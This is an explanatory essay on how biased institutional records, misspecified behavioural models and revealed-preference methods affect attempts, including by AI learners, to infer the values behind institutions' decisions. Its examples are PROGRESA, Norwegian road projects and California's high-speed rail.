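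Officials can also change the record later. Kitsuse and Cicourel mention offences that officials relabel because of weak evidence or a deal. Edwin Lemert, whose research on American juvenile courts Trace also reviews, found that community pressure sometimes forced probation officers to recommend an outcome that didn't match the file. Some filed an amended petition with "new facts" that suited the decision better. A learner trained to predict decisions from the facts in such files would do well, but it would treat the facts as the cause of the decisions, when officials had chosen the facts to fit the decisions.

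Corrections can introduce a bias even when everyone is honest. If an office corrects a wrong refusal only when the claimant appeals, its corrected files will still contain the errors made against people who don't appeal. Deletion can create false trends. If an office deletes resolved complaints after five years but keeps unresolved ones, its older files will make it look as though it used to resolve none.

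### When a count becomes a target

Incentives can affect each of these steps, and they are strongest when someone judges the institution by its own records. Donald Campbell, a founder of programme evaluation, wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law.

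*Campbell's Law* gives Campbell's example of a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers may leave complaints unrecorded, or record them only after solving the crime. Suppose residents report 100 burglaries and the police solve 20. If officers don't record 50 of the unsolved ones, their success rate rises from 20% to 40%, and burglary seems to have halved. The police may also offer suspects plea bargains in exchange for confessing to crimes they didn't commit. This adds false records of solved crimes, so a learner can't assume that omissions are the only errors in the records.

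Campbell's law also applies when an AI system learns from records. Suppose a city starts to distribute money according to what the system infers from complaint files. Each department has a new reason to record more complaints or fewer, depending on which brings in more money. Files that predate the system don't have this particular distortion, but they gradually go out of date.

### Several unknowns, one number

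A simple formula shows how these steps combine:

Expected records = N × w × a × q

N is the number of people, and w is the share of them who want a service. Of those, a is the share who get through, which depends on contact and the official's discretion. q is the share of these cases that someone writes down and nobody later deletes. The formula leaves out false records.

Suppose an office serves 1,000 people and records every case it accepts, so q = 1. If 30% of people want the service and all of them get through, the office will have 300 records. If 60% want it and only half get through, it will also have 300. A learner deciding whether to expand the service must distinguish these cases, because in the second case 300 people want the service but don't get it.

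More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. If the office served a million people and had 300,000 records, the learner could estimate the product w × a × q to within about 0.001, but both explanations would still fit perfectly. In statistical terms, the product is identifiable but w is not. Since a and q can't be greater than 1, the records do show that at least 30% of people want the service, but the true share could be as high as 100%.

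An outside estimate of a narrows this range. Suppose an auditor follows 200 people who want the service and finds that 100 of them get through. Then a is about 0.5, and w is about 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Allowing for sampling error, w probably lies between 0.53 and 0.70. The auditor can therefore learn more about w from 200 observations of the right kind than from a million records. A later section covers statistical methods for making such estimates when nobody can follow people directly.

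In the Pennsylvania food-assistance experiment, *a* changed while *w* stayed about the same, and enrolment tripled. A learner that assumed *a* was constant would conclude that three times as many people wanted the benefit.

### Missing people, missing outcomes and stand-ins

Records can mislead in three ways that people often lump together as "bias", and a clinic like Garfinkel's could suffer from all of them.

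Selection determines which people or events enter the record. Someone who needs treatment but never contacts the clinic has no file. If the people who contact it are unusually well informed or desperate, the files won't accurately reflect what local people need, however carefully the staff keep them.

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for the people an earlier decision let through. Suppose 100 people apply to a clinic, which accepts 40, and 30 of those improve. The clinic's success rate is 75%, but nobody knows how the other 60 would have done, so the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 90% if it had treated everyone. A learner could compare each refused applicant with a similar one whom the clinic accepted, but this works only if the files contain the information the clinicians used to decide. They may have preferred applicants who seemed motivated, and motivation was stated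 in only 28% of cases in Garfinkel's files.

A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of an unrecorded one that matters. The clinic's files usually showed how many days a patient had spent in treatment, which a learner might take as a measure of how much the treatment had helped. But some patients stay because they are getting better and others because they aren't. Using health spending as a proxy for medical need has caused serious harm, as a later section discusses.

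Each problem needs different evidence. To correct for selection, the learner needs information about people who never applied. To correct for selective labels, it needs outcomes for some applicants whom the clinic would normally refuse, which it could get if the clinic gave a few places by lottery. Neither would help with the proxy, because the files would still record only the number of days, so someone would have to ask a sample of patients how they were.

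### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Even with complete and accurate records, a learner's conclusions depend on its behavioural model. All such models are simplifications, so it matters how much error they can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how much the standard models can tolerate.

One model of learning from behavior assumes that a person has a true reward function R*, and that some process g turns it into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in each situation. The learner observes π but assumes that a different process, f, produced it, so it settles on a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = π. The question is how much f can differ from g before R_h is wrong.

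Skalse and Abate use two tests of whether R_h is good enough. The easier test requires R_h to have the same best policies as R*. The harder one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as R*, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

| What the learner assumes about people | When it finds the best policies despite an error | When it ranks all policies correctly despite an error |
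| --- | --- | --- |
| They always choose the best action | Never | Never |
| They choose better actions more often (the noisily rational model) | When people take the best action most often in every situation, and every action sometimes | When the only error is in β |
| They trade reward against keeping their actions varied (maximum causal entropy) | No simple condition | When the only error is in the weight on variety |

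The noisily rational model does fairly well. A learner can be quite wrong about how people make mistakes and still learn what they want most, as long as the choice people make most often is the best one. This condition often fails for benefit claims. For example, most of the Californians who received letters about an unclaimed tax credit still didn't claim it.

The tolerance for errors in β is also limited, because it requires β to be the same in every situation. A caseworker who is careful in the morning and rushed by the end of the day has two values of β, and a learner that uses a single value for her may rank her priorities wrongly.

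None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor γ or the transition function. The discount factor measures how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the transition function gives the probability that each action leads to each outcome. For an institution, the transition function includes enforcement, such as the chance that an auditor checks a file or that a tribunal overturns a refusal. A learner that uses the wrong probabilities can be wrong about what officials want, even if its model of how they make decisions is exactly right.

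### When the error is small

These results concern whether the inferred reward is exactly right in the relevant respect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one.

The error is a distance between reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart, so a learner with an error of 0.5 has done about as well as picking a reward function at random. According to the theorems, if the learner's γ or transition function is even slightly wrong, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This applies to all three standard models and probably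 to most others.

A small example based on theirs shows why. Suppose a caseworker can close a claim now, or ask for a second medical report and close it one step later. Closing it now is worth 1 to her. The learner assumes that γ is 0.90, but it is really 0.91, and the learner is considering two hypotheses:

- Asking for the report and closing the claim later are both worth 0.
- Asking for the report is worth −450, and closing the claim later is worth 500.

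With γ at 0.90, the second hypothesis makes the slower route worth −450 + 0.90 × 500 = 0, the same value as under the first hypothesis. Both predict that she will usually close the claim now, so the learner can't tell them apart. But with the true γ of 0.91, the second hypothesis makes the slower route worth −450 + 455 = 5, and she would prefer it. If the first hypothesis is true and the learner settles on the second, it will wrongly conclude that she prefers the slower route.

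Errors about enforcement have a similar effect. Suppose an official can refer suspected fraud to a court, and the learner assumes that half of all referrals end in a conviction. Under that assumption, an official who doesn't care about the result and one who values a conviction at 100 and an acquittal at −100 both expect to gain nothing from a referral, so they would behave alike. If the true conviction rate is 60%, a referral is worth 20 to the second official and still nothing to the first. A learner that believes the rate is 50% could mistake the first official for the second.

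One could object that nobody's preferences look like −450 and 500, and Skalse and Abate agree that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to remove the guarantee. If the learner in the first example could rule out potential rewards above 10, a similar trick would change the value of the slower route by only about 0.1, too little to reverse a preference worth 1. But the learner would have to know, from some source other than the records, that the true reward is among those it hasn't ruled out.

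Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan. These confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that making the model more accurate can reduce them. Improving the model can therefore still help, but the theorems show that a nearly correct model does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions.

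A further theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose a caseworker has a slight preference for awarding claims, worth 0.01, and β is 1. She will award 50.25% of them. A caseworker with an equally slight preference for refusing would award 49.75%. If clerks lose 2% of the first caseworker's award records and none of her refusals, her files will look like the second's. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, there are reward functions that produce behaviour this similar but favour opposite choices. Requiring all rewards to be large doesn't solve the problem, because most of a reward's size can lie in parts that don't affect any choice, such as a salary she receives whatever she decides. Lost records matter much less when preferences are strong. If she awards 95% of claims, the same loss lowers the recorded figure only to 94.9%.

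### When the agent is an organisation

The theorems are about one agent with one reward function. Skalse and Abate list environments with several agents as future work. They also assume unlimited data, whereas an office has a finite number of files and its rules change.

The negative results still apply to organisations. An office where everyone has the same aims behaves like a single agent, so a method guaranteed to work for all organisations would have to work for that office. The theorems rule out such a guarantee for the standard models when γ or the transition function is slightly wrong, unless the learner can exclude the troublesome reward functions in advance.

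The reassuring results don't carry over in the same way, because an organisation may not have a single reward function to find. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers with equal caseloads. In borderline cases, 60 of them always award the benefit and 40 always refuse it, so the files show that 60% of borderline claims succeed. With β at 1, the noisily rational model fits this rate perfectly with a single caseworker who values an award 0.41 more than a refusal, although nobody in the office has that preference. If management then adds a form to every award that takes a caseworker 0.5 in effort, the model predicts that awards will fall to 48%. If the real caseworkers have strong views, awards will stay at 60%.

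Group decisions may not fit any reward function. For example, a panel of three might choose between two forms of support at a time, by majority vote. The first member ranks cash above training and training above home help. The second ranks training above home help and home help above cash, and the third ranks home help above cash and cash above training. The panel will choose cash over training, training over home help, and home help over cash. The panel therefore has no favourite for the learner to discover, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

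People in an organisation also differ in how far ahead they look. A caseworker may be thinking about today's target, her manager about this year's budget and a minister about the next election. A learner that treats the office as one agent has to give it a single discount factor, which will be wrong for most of the people in it.

If the files show who made each decision, the learner can avoid some of these problems by modelling each caseworker separately. It would then find the 60 generous caseworkers and the 40 strict ones. But it would still need to know what each was free to do and what they expected to happen if they broke a rule, since a caseworker may be strict only because her manager checks her awards.

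## How can the values behind an institution's decisions be estimated?

An organisation's decisions can follow a consistent rule even if nobody who works there holds the values that the rule implies. The American economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, looked for such a rule in the California Division of Highways' choices of freeway routes. He had set out the theory in a 1975 paper with the same title. He wanted a criterion such that the organisation "behaves as if it were following this decision rule". Finding such a criterion is easier than finding out what the engineers wanted, because it can describe their choices well even if none of them ever thought of it.

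### Freeways in California

McFadden dates the work to 1964 in *Daniel L. McFadden*, his biography for the Nobel Foundation. Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student, wanted to use her data on the routing decisions to study how institutions choose. McFadden built her a statistical model of the bureaucracy's choices, based on a theory of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce. The model, now called multinomial logit, uses the same formula as the noisily rational model in the first section. Economists have since used it to study how people travel and which make of car they buy.

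Freeway routing suits the model because planners pick from a short list of routes. Each route has features, such as its construction cost and the number of homes in its way. The model gives each route a score, usually a weighted sum of its features, and the researcher looks for the weights that make the planners' actual choices most probable.

Suppose the Division can build through a valley for $40 million and demolish 220 homes, or along a hillside for $50 million and demolish 20. If it picks the hillside, it acts as if sparing 200 homes is worth at least $10 million, or $50,000 a home. If it refuses to spend an extra $16 million to spare 200 homes elsewhere, it acts as if sparing a home is worth less than $80,000. Further choices would narrow the range. The model allows for some randomness, so one choice that doesn't fit won't ruin the estimate.

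McFadden tested what form of benefit-cost calculation the Division used, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes. The indirect costs were contentious. In *The Highway Administrator Looks at Values*, two Division officials, Legarra and Lammers, denied that highway engineers were insensitive to "community values", though they saw room for improvement. Estimated weights can be used to check such a claim, since an agency that cares about neighbourhoods should sometimes pay more to spare them. Later studies also test for political influence, including *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, by Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), which examines California's high-speed rail line.

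### Roads in Norway and Sweden

The method always produces weights, but they may explain very little about the decisions. *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrøm and Elvik, 1997) applied a version of McFadden's model to how Norway's regional road authorities ranked competing projects. Costs and benefits had a statistically significant but small effect on the ranking. Officials gave more weight to costs than to benefits, and preferred small projects to large ones with the same benefit-cost ratio. The models explained only a small part of the priorities.

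*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) compares Norway with Sweden. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects went ahead. In Sweden, civil servants responded strongly to benefit-cost ratios, especially for expensive projects, while politicians responded weakly and only for small projects. Pooling the two groups' decisions would hide this difference.

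A poor fit doesn't mean that the decisions were random, and interviews can help explain them. Nyborg (1996), in *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reported interviews with all 16 people who had sat on the Norwegian parliament's transport committee in 1993. They had considered a tunnel to the island of Magerøya, which needed about $70 million of government money. Its benefit-cost ratio was 0.5, and a project needed more than 1 to count as worthwhile. Eleven of the 16 were against it or sceptical, yet it went ahead. A Labour member explained that a prominent colleague had promised the tunnel on a campaign tour and that the party had supported it out of loyalty.

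In another case, a member strongly opposed a project with a ratio of 0.2, a bridge and tunnel to an island of 1,800 people, but didn't resist it because local people agreed that they wanted it. The members valued keeping a colleague's promise and respecting local opinion. No list of road features includes these values, so a model fitted to these decisions would wrongly infer that the committee valued island connections very highly. The members made some use of the ratios, mostly to choose which projects to examine more closely.

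### Weights implied by a tax schedule

Governments rarely state how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one, but economists can work out what answer would justify a government's taxes. They look for welfare weights, which are how much a policy counts a gain to one person relative to the same gain to another. The usual theory of taxation starts with welfare weights and derives the best tax schedule. The "inverse optimum" approach instead starts with the actual schedule, assumes that the government considers it the best available, and derives the weights.

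The calculation depends on what a transfer really costs. If the government gives low earners another $1 each, some may work less and pay less tax, so that each dollar costs $1.20. If it cuts high earners' tax rates enough to save them $1 each, some may earn more and pay part of the money back, so that each dollar costs $0.70. Let F(y) be the extra cost caused by such changes in behaviour among people with income y. In the example, F is 0.20 for low earners and −0.30 for high earners. On the best schedule, the last dollar of public money must do the same amount of good at every income, because otherwise the government could improve matters by moving it. If g(y) is the welfare weight, this means that

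g(y) / (1 + F(y)) is the same for every income y

Only the ratios between weights matter, so economists can set this constant to 1, which gives

g(y) = 1 + F(y)

The welfare weight at each income is therefore the cost to the government of giving people at that income $1 (Hendren, 2020, *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*). In the example, the weights are 1.20 for low earners and 0.70 for high earners, so the government acts as if a dollar matters about 1.7 times as much to a low earner as to a high earner.

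To measure economic efficiency in the United States, Hendren estimates that gains to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. These weights reflect the rate at which the tax system can move money between people, since making taxes less progressive could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into about $1.50 to $2 of benefit to the rich. Hendren doesn't have to assume that anybody chose the weights, which would be the same if the tax schedule were left over from an old compromise. Interpreting them as American values requires the further assumption that someone designed the schedule to be optimal.

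That assumption can lead to odd results. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax–benefit revealed social preferences*, found that under some plausible assumptions about how people adjust their work in response to taxes, France appeared to give its richest taxpayers a negative weight. This happens when a tax rate is so high that cutting it would bring in more revenue. If a tax cut that saves the rich $1 raises revenue by $0.10, their weight is −0.10, as if the government would give up revenue to make them worse off. Some French voters might want that, but officials may instead have expected the rich to respond less to taxes than the economists assumed. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, as the previous section described.

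### Who gains more, and who counts more

A tax schedule treats people according to their income and changes how much money they keep, whereas a welfare programme may take many characteristics into account and affect health and schooling as well as spending. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extended the inverse-optimum idea to such programmes. The method works only if researchers can estimate how much each household would gain.

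Suppose a programme would bring a gain of 10 to each household in group A and 20 to each in group B, and the government ranks B first. Helping a household in B is worth 20 times the weight the government gives B, and helping one in A is worth 10 times the weight it gives A, so the ranking implies only that B's weight is more than half of A's. The government might value B's households more than A's, equally or somewhat less, even though it ranks B first.

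Differences within the groups narrow the range. If the government ranks a household in B, which would gain 14, above a household in A, which would gain 10, B's weight must be more than 10/14, or 0.71, of A's. If it ranks another household in B, which would gain 12, below the same household in A, B's weight must be less than 10/12, or 0.83, of A's. The government would then be giving B less weight than A, even though B's households usually came first.

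Björkegren and colleagues write the value to the policy of treating household *i* as

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σ bⱼ Δvᵢⱼ + a), summing over every outcome j

Here xᵢ is a list of the household's characteristics, such as income and size, and w(xᵢ) is its welfare weight. Δvᵢⱼ is the programme's effect on outcome j for that household, for example on its children's health. The coefficient bⱼ is the value the policy implies for that outcome, and *a* is the value of including a household regardless of the measured outcomes.

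The estimation has two steps. The researchers first predict Δvᵢⱼ for every household, ideally from a randomised trial. They then look for the values of w, b and a that make the programme's actual ranking most probable. For this they use McFadden's model again and again down the list. The probability that household *i* takes its place, given the households that are left, is

exp(ΔSᵢ) / Σ exp(ΔSₖ), summing over household i and every household k ranked below it

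Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking. Suppose that, under one set of weights, three households have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the programme ranks them in that order. The first household has a 67% chance of coming top, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the ranking has a probability of about 0.49. Under weights that made the three equally valuable, the probability would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17, so the ranking is evidence for the first set of weights over the second.

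### Why the ranking isn't enough

Even with perfect estimates of who gains, this procedure can't separate w from b without a further assumption. If welfare weights may depend on every characteristic that affects the gains, they can explain any pattern in the ranking even when every bⱼ is zero. For example, if households with more young women gain more from a programme and also rank higher, the policy might be rewarding the larger gain or favouring households with young women.

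The researchers address this with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. They chose fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 and of men aged 55 or over. Two households may have the same income, size and other characteristics that count towards the weight, but different expected gains because of their composition. Their relative ranks are evidence of how much the gains count in the policy. The researchers can then compare households with similar gains but different characteristics to estimate the welfare weights.

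The argument for this assumption is that preferences tend to be coarser than effects. A minister may want to favour large or poor families, but is unlikely to care how many men over 55 live in them. The ranking itself can't confirm the assumption, but Björkegren and colleagues warn that an excluded characteristic must not be a sign of something else policymakers care about, such as an unmeasured need. That could be a problem in their own application, because the Mexican poverty score used household structure as one of its signs of poverty.

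A researcher who doesn't want to make the assumption can fix some of the values instead. For example, they could assume that only health matters and ask what welfare weights would then justify the ranking. The answer depends on the researcher's explicit value judgement.

### PROGRESA

The method was applied to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico's federal government began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they visited the doctor regularly or sent their children to school. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, and the other 186 joined in 2000. Comparing the two groups shows that, among eligible households, the payments raised consumption by about 16% on average and slightly reduced how often young children were ill, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households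 than in others.

A poverty score determined which households in a village could join. The researchers analysed the ranking of 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. They measured gains as changes in consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days. For each characteristic, the table shows its effect on priority before accounting for these gains and the implied welfare weight after accounting for them. Both columns are in log points, where 0.1 is an increase of roughly 10%.

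| Household characteristic | Effect on priority | Implied welfare weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income, per log point | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

PROGRESA's ranking alone implies that helping an indigenous household was worth about 1.8 times as much as helping an otherwise similar non-indigenous household. But indigenous households also gained more from the programme, and after accounting for this, their implied welfare weight is about 16% lower than that of other households (95% interval −0.225 to −0.042 log points). The programme's apparent preference for poorer, larger and less educated households mostly remained after the same correction.

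A hypothetical policy helps to explain the change of sign. Björkegren and colleagues calculated how PROGRESA would have ranked households if it had valued outcomes as it did but given every household the same weight. Indigenous households would then have had a priority of about 2.0 log points, far above the actual 0.61. The actual ranking placed them higher than other households, but not as high as their larger gains would justify.

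The negative weight describes PROGRESA's allocation in the same "as if" sense as McFadden's criterion, so it could arise without anyone at the program wanting it. Officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as language, occupation and housing. They presented the resulting lists at village meetings, which changed the classification of only a few households. The formula was meant to identify poor households and did not compare what different households would gain.

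The sign of the indigenous weight is also less certain than the narrow interval implies. The main analysis measures consumption in logs, so an extra 30 pesos counts for more in a household that spends little. When the researchers counted every peso equally, the weight became positive, though still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. The same happened when they used only which households were eligible and ignored their ranking. Fixing the value of outcomes in advance, instead of using the exclusion restriction, also gave a positive weight, in most cases smaller than in the raw ranking. It is safer to conclude that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households than that the programme valued those households less. Under a new poverty score that Mexico adopted in 2003, the estimated weight was slightly positive (0.062).

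### Did the programme defer to households?

The method can also test whether a policy respects the choices of the people it helps. Suppose a mother receives an extra 100 pesos and can spend it on food or save it. If she has already divided her budget as she thinks best, a little more money is worth about the same to her either way. A government that shares her priorities will care how much the money eases her budget, but not what she does with it. So in the model, bⱼ should be zero for every outcome that households choose for themselves.

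Björkegren and colleagues rejected this hypothesis, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, and concluded that the programme valued outcomes differently from the households. Most of the evidence comes from consumption, which the programme seemed to value more than households did. The estimates for schooling and sickness were imprecise, and together those outcomes accounted for less than 1% of the programme's estimated value. This form of paternalism is surprising because the programme's documents stressed children's health and education.

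There may be a less paternalistic explanation. For simplicity, the researchers assume that the transfer eases every household's budget constraint equally. If it eased the constraint more for some households, and their consumption also rose most, a government could rank them higher because of that greater relief while fully accepting their choices. The test would still reject deference. Its tiny p-value rules out chance within the model, but doesn't establish that the assumption of equal relief is true.

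### What else could explain the weights

If a policy depends on a factor missing from the model, the method attributes that factor's effect to whatever is correlated with it. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy, where the bias may look like a preference about income if the analyst leaves race out. Similarly, an official may care about need, which nobody measures, and use food consumption as a sign of it. The method could then wrongly conclude that she values everybody equally and wants people to eat more. The Norwegian campaign promise is a motive of this kind, and an analyst would find it hard to anticipate.

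Officials may also have been wrong about who would gain. The method uses effects that researchers estimated after the programme began, but the officials had only their expectations. If the designers of PROGRESA expected every household to gain equally, they intended to give indigenous households the positive weight of 0.61 found in the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues suggest showing policymakers the estimates so that they can change the policy if it doesn't match their values. The policymakers' reactions would also be useful evidence for a learner, because an official who is surprised by the negative weight and wants to correct it reveals more about her values than the original ranking did.

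The analysis also assumes that any effects it doesn't measure are either zero or carry no weight in the policy. Some households may invest part of the money and earn more years later, which the three outcomes wouldn't capture. If officials cared about that later income, the model would attribute its influence to other outcomes or to the households' characteristics. Families in the programme also shared money with neighbours outside it. This would distort the comparison only if some types of household shared more than others, but the trial could measure only average sharing.

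These problems matter less for an audit than for imitation. An auditor can report that a programme's choices are consistent with certain weights, then ask officials to defend those weights or compare them with what residents say they want, as Björkegren and colleagues did in a survey. An AI system that adopted the weights as its objective would repeat any mistake in the original policy more consistently. Ignoring the question of weights doesn't make a system neutral either. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out that equal weights are also a value judgement, and that training a model for average accuracy already involves a judgement about whose correct predictions count.

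### Learning a whole welfare function

PROGRESA's estimated value is a weighted sum over households, so a large gain to one can make up for small losses to many. Some decision-makers care more about how the worst-off person fares. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied whether a learner can discover such attitudes to fairness from past decisions. They assume that the decision-maker is maximising a power mean of people's utilities, where utility is a number for how good a decision is for each person:

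M = (Σ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p), summing over every person i

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s utility, which must be positive, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The parameter p describes the attitude to inequality. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, as a utilitarian would want. As p falls, low utilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes a product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person matters.

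Suppose an official weights two people equally and must choose between a policy that gives them utilities of 9 and 1 and another that gives each of them 4. At p = 1 the policies are worth 5 and 4, so she picks the unequal one. At p = 0 they are worth 3 and 4, so she picks the equal one. She is indifferent at p = 0.5, where both are worth 4. If she picks the equal policy, the learner can infer that p is below 0.5. If she then picks the unequal policy over one that gives each person 3.5, p must be above about 0.26.

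Pardeshi and colleagues consider a learner that sees either the decision-maker's score for each policy or comparisons, which show only which of two policies she preferred. Scores are more informative, but officials seldom give them, while comparisons can come from past choices. If the learner knows each person's weight, the number of scores it needs doesn't grow with the number of people, d, and the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to log d. If it must also learn the weights, both numbers grow with d log d. For 1,000 people, having to learn the weights multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1,000.

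Mistakes in the records increase the number of comparisons the learner needs. If each recorded comparison has a probability ρ (rho) of being reversed, this number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The learner needs about four times as many comparisons when a quarter are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are, and at 50% the records contain no information.

So the problem is learnable in principle, but the guarantees are weak for the number of decisions an institution is likely to make. For 1,000 people with equal weights, the theorem for error-free comparisons guarantees with 95% confidence that a million comparisons will bring the learner's error rate within about 28 percentage points of the best achievable. It guarantees nothing for a few thousand comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and the researchers' practical algorithm worked on simulated data and on data from an American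 food charity. But their motivating example is the thousands of decisions US health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, which were far from the independent samples the theorems assume.

The guarantees also concern predicting the decision-maker's choices, which can be much easier than learning her values. If every past case had one policy that was better for everybody, any value of p would predict her choices perfectly. Those predictions would not show how she would treat a conflict between rich and poor.

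The biggest assumption is that the learner knows every person's utility under every policy, including policies nobody adopted. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, although earlier researchers had estimated such utilities for the food charity's donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipient organisations. Errors in the utilities can lead the learner to infer the wrong values. Suppose the official picks a policy that gives two people utilities of 9 and 1 over one that gives them 4 and 4. The learner will infer that she tolerates a lot of inequality. But if she expected the first policy to give them 9 and 5, she thought it was better for both people, so her choice is not evidence of how much inequality she tolerates.

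## Do an institution's values match those of the public?

The values implied by a policy may differ from what its officials want and from what the public wants. The Magerøya tunnel in the previous section went ahead although most of the transport committee opposed or doubted it. We can't infer what the Norwegian public thought of the tunnel from either the decision to build it or the committee's views.

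A learner that infers an official's wants from a policy has to assume that the official understood the policy's effects and was free to choose a different policy. Inferring the public's wants requires assumptions about representation, namely how people's wishes turn into decisions and how much each person's wishes count.

Suppose some residents of a town think a dollar should count twice as much if it goes to a poor household, and the rest think it should count the same for everybody. The town's taxes imply a weight of 1.2 for a dollar that goes to a poor household. If policy averages residents' views and everyone has equal influence, then 20% of residents hold the first view. But 80% might hold it and have only a fifth of the total influence. The tax records fit both explanations equally well.

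### Voters and planners in California

In November 2008, Californians voted on whether the state should borrow nearly $10 billion to start building a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles, with later branches to Sacramento and San Diego. The proposition passed with 52.6% of the vote. Because voters judged a published plan, Fajgelbaum and colleagues could estimate the voters' preferences from the results and the planners' preferences from the locations they chose for the 24 stations.

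The researchers first modelled how the railway would change real incomes in nearly 7,900 census tracts, the small districts used for population statistics. The model included time savings, fares and the taxes needed to fund construction. They then compared these predictions with the vote in each tract, controlling for party registration, demographics and votes on two other propositions about clean fuels and transport. Planners might have put stations where people already liked the project, which would make income gains seem to influence votes more than they did. To address this, the researchers also used each tract's average gain across 100 simulated networks with randomly placed stations.

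Voters did respond to their expected gains. In the model, if a share v of a tract's voters support the railway, a small increase in its income raises that share by

θ × v × (1 − v) × the proportional increase in income

θ is about 64 under the cost projections published in 2008. An income gain of 0.1% therefore raises the vote for the project by about 1.6 percentage points in an evenly split tract, but by only about 0.6 points where 90% already support it. A planner looking for votes should favour tracts where opinion is divided.

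To find out whether the planners did this, Fajgelbaum and colleagues compared the actual plan with hundreds of alternatives that each moved one station. Suppose one move would have raised incomes by 0.02% but lost 0.1 points of the statewide vote. If planners rejected it, they acted as if a point of the vote was worth at least 0.2% of income. If they also rejected a move that would have gained 0.1 points but lowered incomes by 0.15%, they acted as if a point was worth at most 1.5%. The researchers averaged over groups of moves because planners could have misjudged any single one.

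In the latest version, revised in July 2024, the planners acted as if one percentage point of the vote was worth about 0.89% of Californians' income, with a 95% confidence set from 0.64% to 1.14%. Under the more pessimistic cost projections of 2022, the figure was 0.14% (0.10% to 0.18%). Both amounts are large, since the 2008 projections imply the whole network would raise incomes by only 0.13% before construction costs. The planners also seemed to give more weight to places with many college graduates.

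A planner who didn't care about votes would have moved several stations closer to the centres of Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, where support was already high. This would have increased the railway's benefits before construction costs by 15% under the 2008 projections and 25% under the 2022 projections. Most of the extra benefit would have gone to densely populated areas.

The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that the planners deliberately placed stations to win votes. Their layout raised their share of the statewide vote by only about 0.02 percentage points over the alternative, or 0.01 using the 2022 projections. It is hard to believe that anyone gave up 15% of the benefits for so small a gain. Another factor, such as the price of land, may have kept stations out of city centres. Fajgelbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator's main shortcoming is that it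 omits unmeasured factors like this, including local differences in cost. In the simplest version of their model, with 2008 costs, the confidence set for the weight on votes also barely includes zero.

The estimated size of the effects has changed a lot between drafts. An earlier draft, *Political Preferences and the Spatial Distribution of Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the railway would raise incomes by 0.32% after costs, whereas the 2024 version estimates a loss of 0.01%. The income gain needed to win one percentage point of the vote in a typical place was 0.2% to 0.4% in the 2023 draft and 0.03% to 0.10% in the 2024 version. Another draft by Fajgelbaum and colleagues reported that ignoring votes would have doubled the projected gains. In all the drafts, the planners favoured votes, and a planner indifferent to votes would have put stations closer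 to the big cities, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

If the study is right, the station map reflects where voters were easiest to win over. The election gave planners a reason to listen to the public, but they had least reason to listen to people who had already made up their minds. A learner that treated the map as a record of what Californians want would conclude that they care more about suburbs than about city centres.

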